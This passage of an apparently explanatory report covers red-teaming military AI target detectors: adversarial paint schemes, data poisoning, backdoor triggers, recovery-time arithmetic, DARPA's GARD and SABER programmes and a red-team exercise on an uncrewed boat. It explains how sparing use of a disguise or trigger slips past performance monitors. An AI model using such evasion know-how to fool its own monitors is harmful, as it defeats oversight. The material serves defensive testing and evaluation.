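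| Pattern | Pasted into the images | Printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|
| Computed with Blue's weights | 85 | 20 |
| Computed on a stand-in | 55 | 12 |
| Random, same colours | 10 | 9 |

A report that gave only the figure of 85 would alarm a commander needlessly. The forecast for an enemy without the weights is 12, and nine of those points come from having any odd pattern on the truck. Confirming the remaining three would take about 2,800 passes with each film, and Blue would do better to use that time testing ordinary unfamiliar paint.

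The bound covers only the kind of change that the testers tried, and it depends on how skilful the attack was. DARPA (2021) reports that developers often believe a defence works broadly, then find that it fails after minor changes to the attack. GARD's public tools therefore include defences that Google researchers know to be broken, so that evaluators can practise finding the faults. A red team should be able to break these defences before it certifies anything else.

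### Recovery time

An accuracy score describes one day, but in a war it also matters how long Blue's detector stays fooled.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the side that did better in the Second World War contest over radio and radar was quick to recognise when the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a new one. They adapted this process to AI as a cycle with rough durations.

| Step | Duration |
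|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts |
| Develop a software fix or new procedure | Days to weeks |
| Distribute a software update | Hours |
| Train people in a new procedure | Weeks |

Recovery time can be defined as the number of days from the first attacked truck until the fielded system finds such trucks nearly as often as plain ones, say within five points. The trucks that Blue misses in the meantime are roughly

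trucks per day × drop in detection rate × recovery time

Suppose 20 trucks a day pass under Blue's drones. A detector that loses 40 percentage points to a new paint scheme and takes 20 days to recover misses 160 trucks it would otherwise have found. One that loses 60 points but recovers in five days misses only 60. In an accuracy test, the first detector would rank higher.

#### Why noticing takes so long

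The unpredictable first step can be quantified. Suppose analysts check the detector each day against ten trucks that Blue knows about from another source. The detector normally misses one truck in ten. If the analysts raise an alarm on any day with four or more misses, they will get a false alarm about once every 78 days.

If Red paints every truck and the detector misses half of the painted ones, the alarm has an 83 percent chance of going off each day, so Blue will probably notice on the first or second day. If Red paints only one truck in ten, the overall miss rate rises only from 10 to 14 percent. The alarm then has a 4 percent chance of going off each day, and Blue waits 25 days on average. Red can therefore keep a disguise effective for much longer by using it sparingly, though it protects fewer trucks. In both cases, an alert operator who wonders about the stripes would catch the disguise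 before the alarm does.

Testers can measure this step with an unannounced drill. The referee puts painted trucks on a training range without telling the unit, starts a clock, and stops it when somebody reports the problem. A second clock runs until the repaired model is on the drones. The second time should include checking for new false alarms on civilian vehicles, because a unit that skips this check will look faster than it is.

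#### How long a paint scheme lasts

Experts expected Russia's zebra stripes to be useful only briefly, and the same probably applies to any one scheme. "Briefly" has to be measured against Blue's recovery time. If Red changes its paint every *L* days and Blue needs *R* days to recover, Blue works at the lower detection rate for a share *R*/*L* of the time. With a normal rate of 90 percent, a drop of 40 points and new paint every 30 days, the average is

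90 − 40 × *R*/30

or 63 percent if Blue takes 20 days and 77 percent if it takes ten. Blue would also reach 77 percent by making the detector twice as robust, so that it lost only 20 points, and still taking 20 days. Halving the recovery time is worth as much as halving the damage, and may well be easier. If Blue needs longer than 30 days, it never catches up, because every repair arrives after the paint it was made for has gone.

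Retraining may become the shortest part of recovery. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that driving software from RACER, an American programme for off-road vehicles, can adapt to new terrain in roughly a day, whereas earlier vehicles often needed weeks. This is a favourable case because operators know when a vehicle has moved to new terrain. If an army takes 25 days to notice the paint and one day to retrain, recovery takes 26 days.

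### What official programmes assume about access

GARD, a four-year programme that DARPA announced in 2019, focused on defences. Its planners listed blind attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the system, among those to defend against, and remarked that researchers had rarely considered them. They wanted at least one physical-world evaluation in each of three phases, but most scenarios were to be digital or simulated. The programme excluded military systems and datasets. It also excluded the invention of new attacks, so the defences faced only published methods.

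GARD's main score shows why the choice of attack matters. If a model scores *N* without an attack, *P* under attack and *M* under attack with the new defence, the defence earns

(*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

which is 1 if it restores everything. The goal for image defences was above 0.3 in the first phase and above 0.95 in the last. RAND's radar detector, retrained on pictures with reflectors, earns (56 − 32) / (57 − 32), or 0.96. That would meet GARD's final goal, but only because the reflector stayed in the middle of the vehicle. A score of this kind needs a note on whether Red was allowed to respond.

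DARPA's *GARD* page lists test software and the APRICOT collection of patch photographs, both available to researchers outside the programme. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received defensive tools from GARD.

#### From network intruders to camouflage

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, makes the opposite assumption about Red. Its committee judged that the most likely attacks come through the network, and that strong cyber defence is the first protection against probably most attacks on AI. That ranking is reasonable for an air force whose models run on servers, but it fits a truck crew badly. The committee added that an enemy without network access could still use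 camouflage, concealment and deception to mislead a system in operation and to poison its training data.

The committee also acknowledged that nobody can test every possible backdoor trigger. Ten shapes in 12 colours, 20 positions and five sizes already make 12,000 markings, and there are about 288 billion ways to combine three of them. The committee suggested instead building a monitor that tracks the system's performance for drops, planting a simulated backdoor, and testing whether the monitor detects it. This is close to the recovery drill, with software in place of the alert operator. But a monitor that measures only average performance would have trouble detecting a rarely used trigger, just as the analysts had trouble with one painted truck in ten.

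Current American rules leave the details of Red's access to the testers. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set must include situations unlike the training data and should grow over time. This protects well against developers tuning the model to the test, and testers could include pictures of striped trucks in the set. The manual also lists robustness to adversarial inputs among the things to measure, and model evaluation may cover performance under adversarial attack. These provisions don't specify what the attacker can reach or know, so two test teams could follow them and still test against very different attackers. The manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI or to systems that learn by trial and error.

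Methods for practitioners are in separate guidebooks, according to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre on cyber security. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February 2025, and one for autonomous systems followed in September. Spoofing probably falls under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024) on survivability, which replaced older memoranda on cyber assessments and electromagnetic effects. A tester using the five-part plan above would have to combine guidance from these documents.

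#### A red team on an uncrewed boat

Walter, a researcher at the University of Plymouth, and two colleagues tried a full red-team exercise on Bauza, an experimental uncrewed boat that the university operates and the Royal Navy uses to explore anti-submarine work (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023, *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*). They first agreed with the owner on the limits of the exercise, the access they would have and how they would disclose any faults. They then gathered information from public sources and the owner, partly to build stand-in models, and ran attacks with and without access to the model's internals.

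For sea trials, the team put a copy of Bauza's AI software on a second boat, Yellow Tin, so that a successful attack couldn't cause a costly collision with the real vessel. The team reports finding numerous weaknesses, including to poisoning and adversarial patches. Blue could similarly test its detector on a cheap drone.

Because the owner cooperates, this test shows what could go wrong but gives a generous estimate of what an enemy could do. Walter and colleagues account for this later by ranking each attack by how easy it is, what the attacker gains and how much harm it does. They therefore judge the enemy's access after the experiments, whereas the truck plan fixes it beforehand. Fixing it first gives a cleaner forecast, but a team with open access may find faults that nobody thought to include in the assumption.

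Bauza also shows that who else sees the change can vary over time. Its operators work over a satellite link that can fail for long periods. The boat must then either drift or carry on with nobody in control, and only the software processes an odd pattern that an operator would have questioned. Tests of the truck-finding drone should therefore include some passes with the video link cut.

#### SABER

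DARPA's current programme, *SABER*, comes closest to battlefield conditions. According to its web page, the programme exists because nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risk to fielded systems is largely unknown. SABER is to build a red team that can serve as a model for others and send it against ground vehicles and drones that the US military could field within one to three years.

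*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme manager's presentation to bidders (Bastian, 2025), marks eight points where an attacker could interfere, from the sensors to the training database. An attacker needs no login for at least three of them: staging the scene to poison training data, interfering with sensors, and placing a patch or trigger in view. Cyber intrusion is also allowed, as long as the effect is on the AI.

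DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) answers most of the five questions.

- **Change:** all methods of access are in scope, and the red team must consider several sensors at once.
- **Knowledge:** the exercises will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, and the team gets general information about the system beforehand.
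- **Time:** each event lasts at least seven days, and Bastian's schedule puts experiments one to three months apart.
- **Feedback:** the team learns from the assessments but has no back-and-forth with Blue.
- **Visibility:** the exercises will test how conspicuous the attacks are, and the results will count their effect on a human supervisor's decisions.

When asked whether Blue was certain to retrain on data the red team had poisoned, DARPA promised to test poisoned data pipelines but did not guarantee retraining. This is the right test condition because Red can't be sure that Blue will retrain on poisoned data either.

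The scoring is less convincing. Bastian's formula for the red team's effectiveness is

1 / (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*)

where *P* is the share of Blue's performance that survives the attack, *T* and *C* are the time and money the attack took, on normalised scales, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. With equal weights, an attack that leaves Blue unharmed (*P* = 1) but costs almost nothing (*T* = *C* = 0.05) scores 2.7. One that cuts Blue's performance to a fifth at middling cost (*T* = *C* = 0.5) scores only 2.5. Unless performance carries most of the weight, the formula rewards cheap failures.

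SABER also times only the red team. Its published measures don't include how long Blue takes to notice an attack and recover, because making Blue more robust is outside its scope, although the red team will share what it finds. The exercises would be a good occasion to record these times.

The work is still at an early stage. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract dated 1 February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) and the SAM Daily's award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Both contracts run into 2028, and no results from the exercises appear to be public as of early December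 2026.
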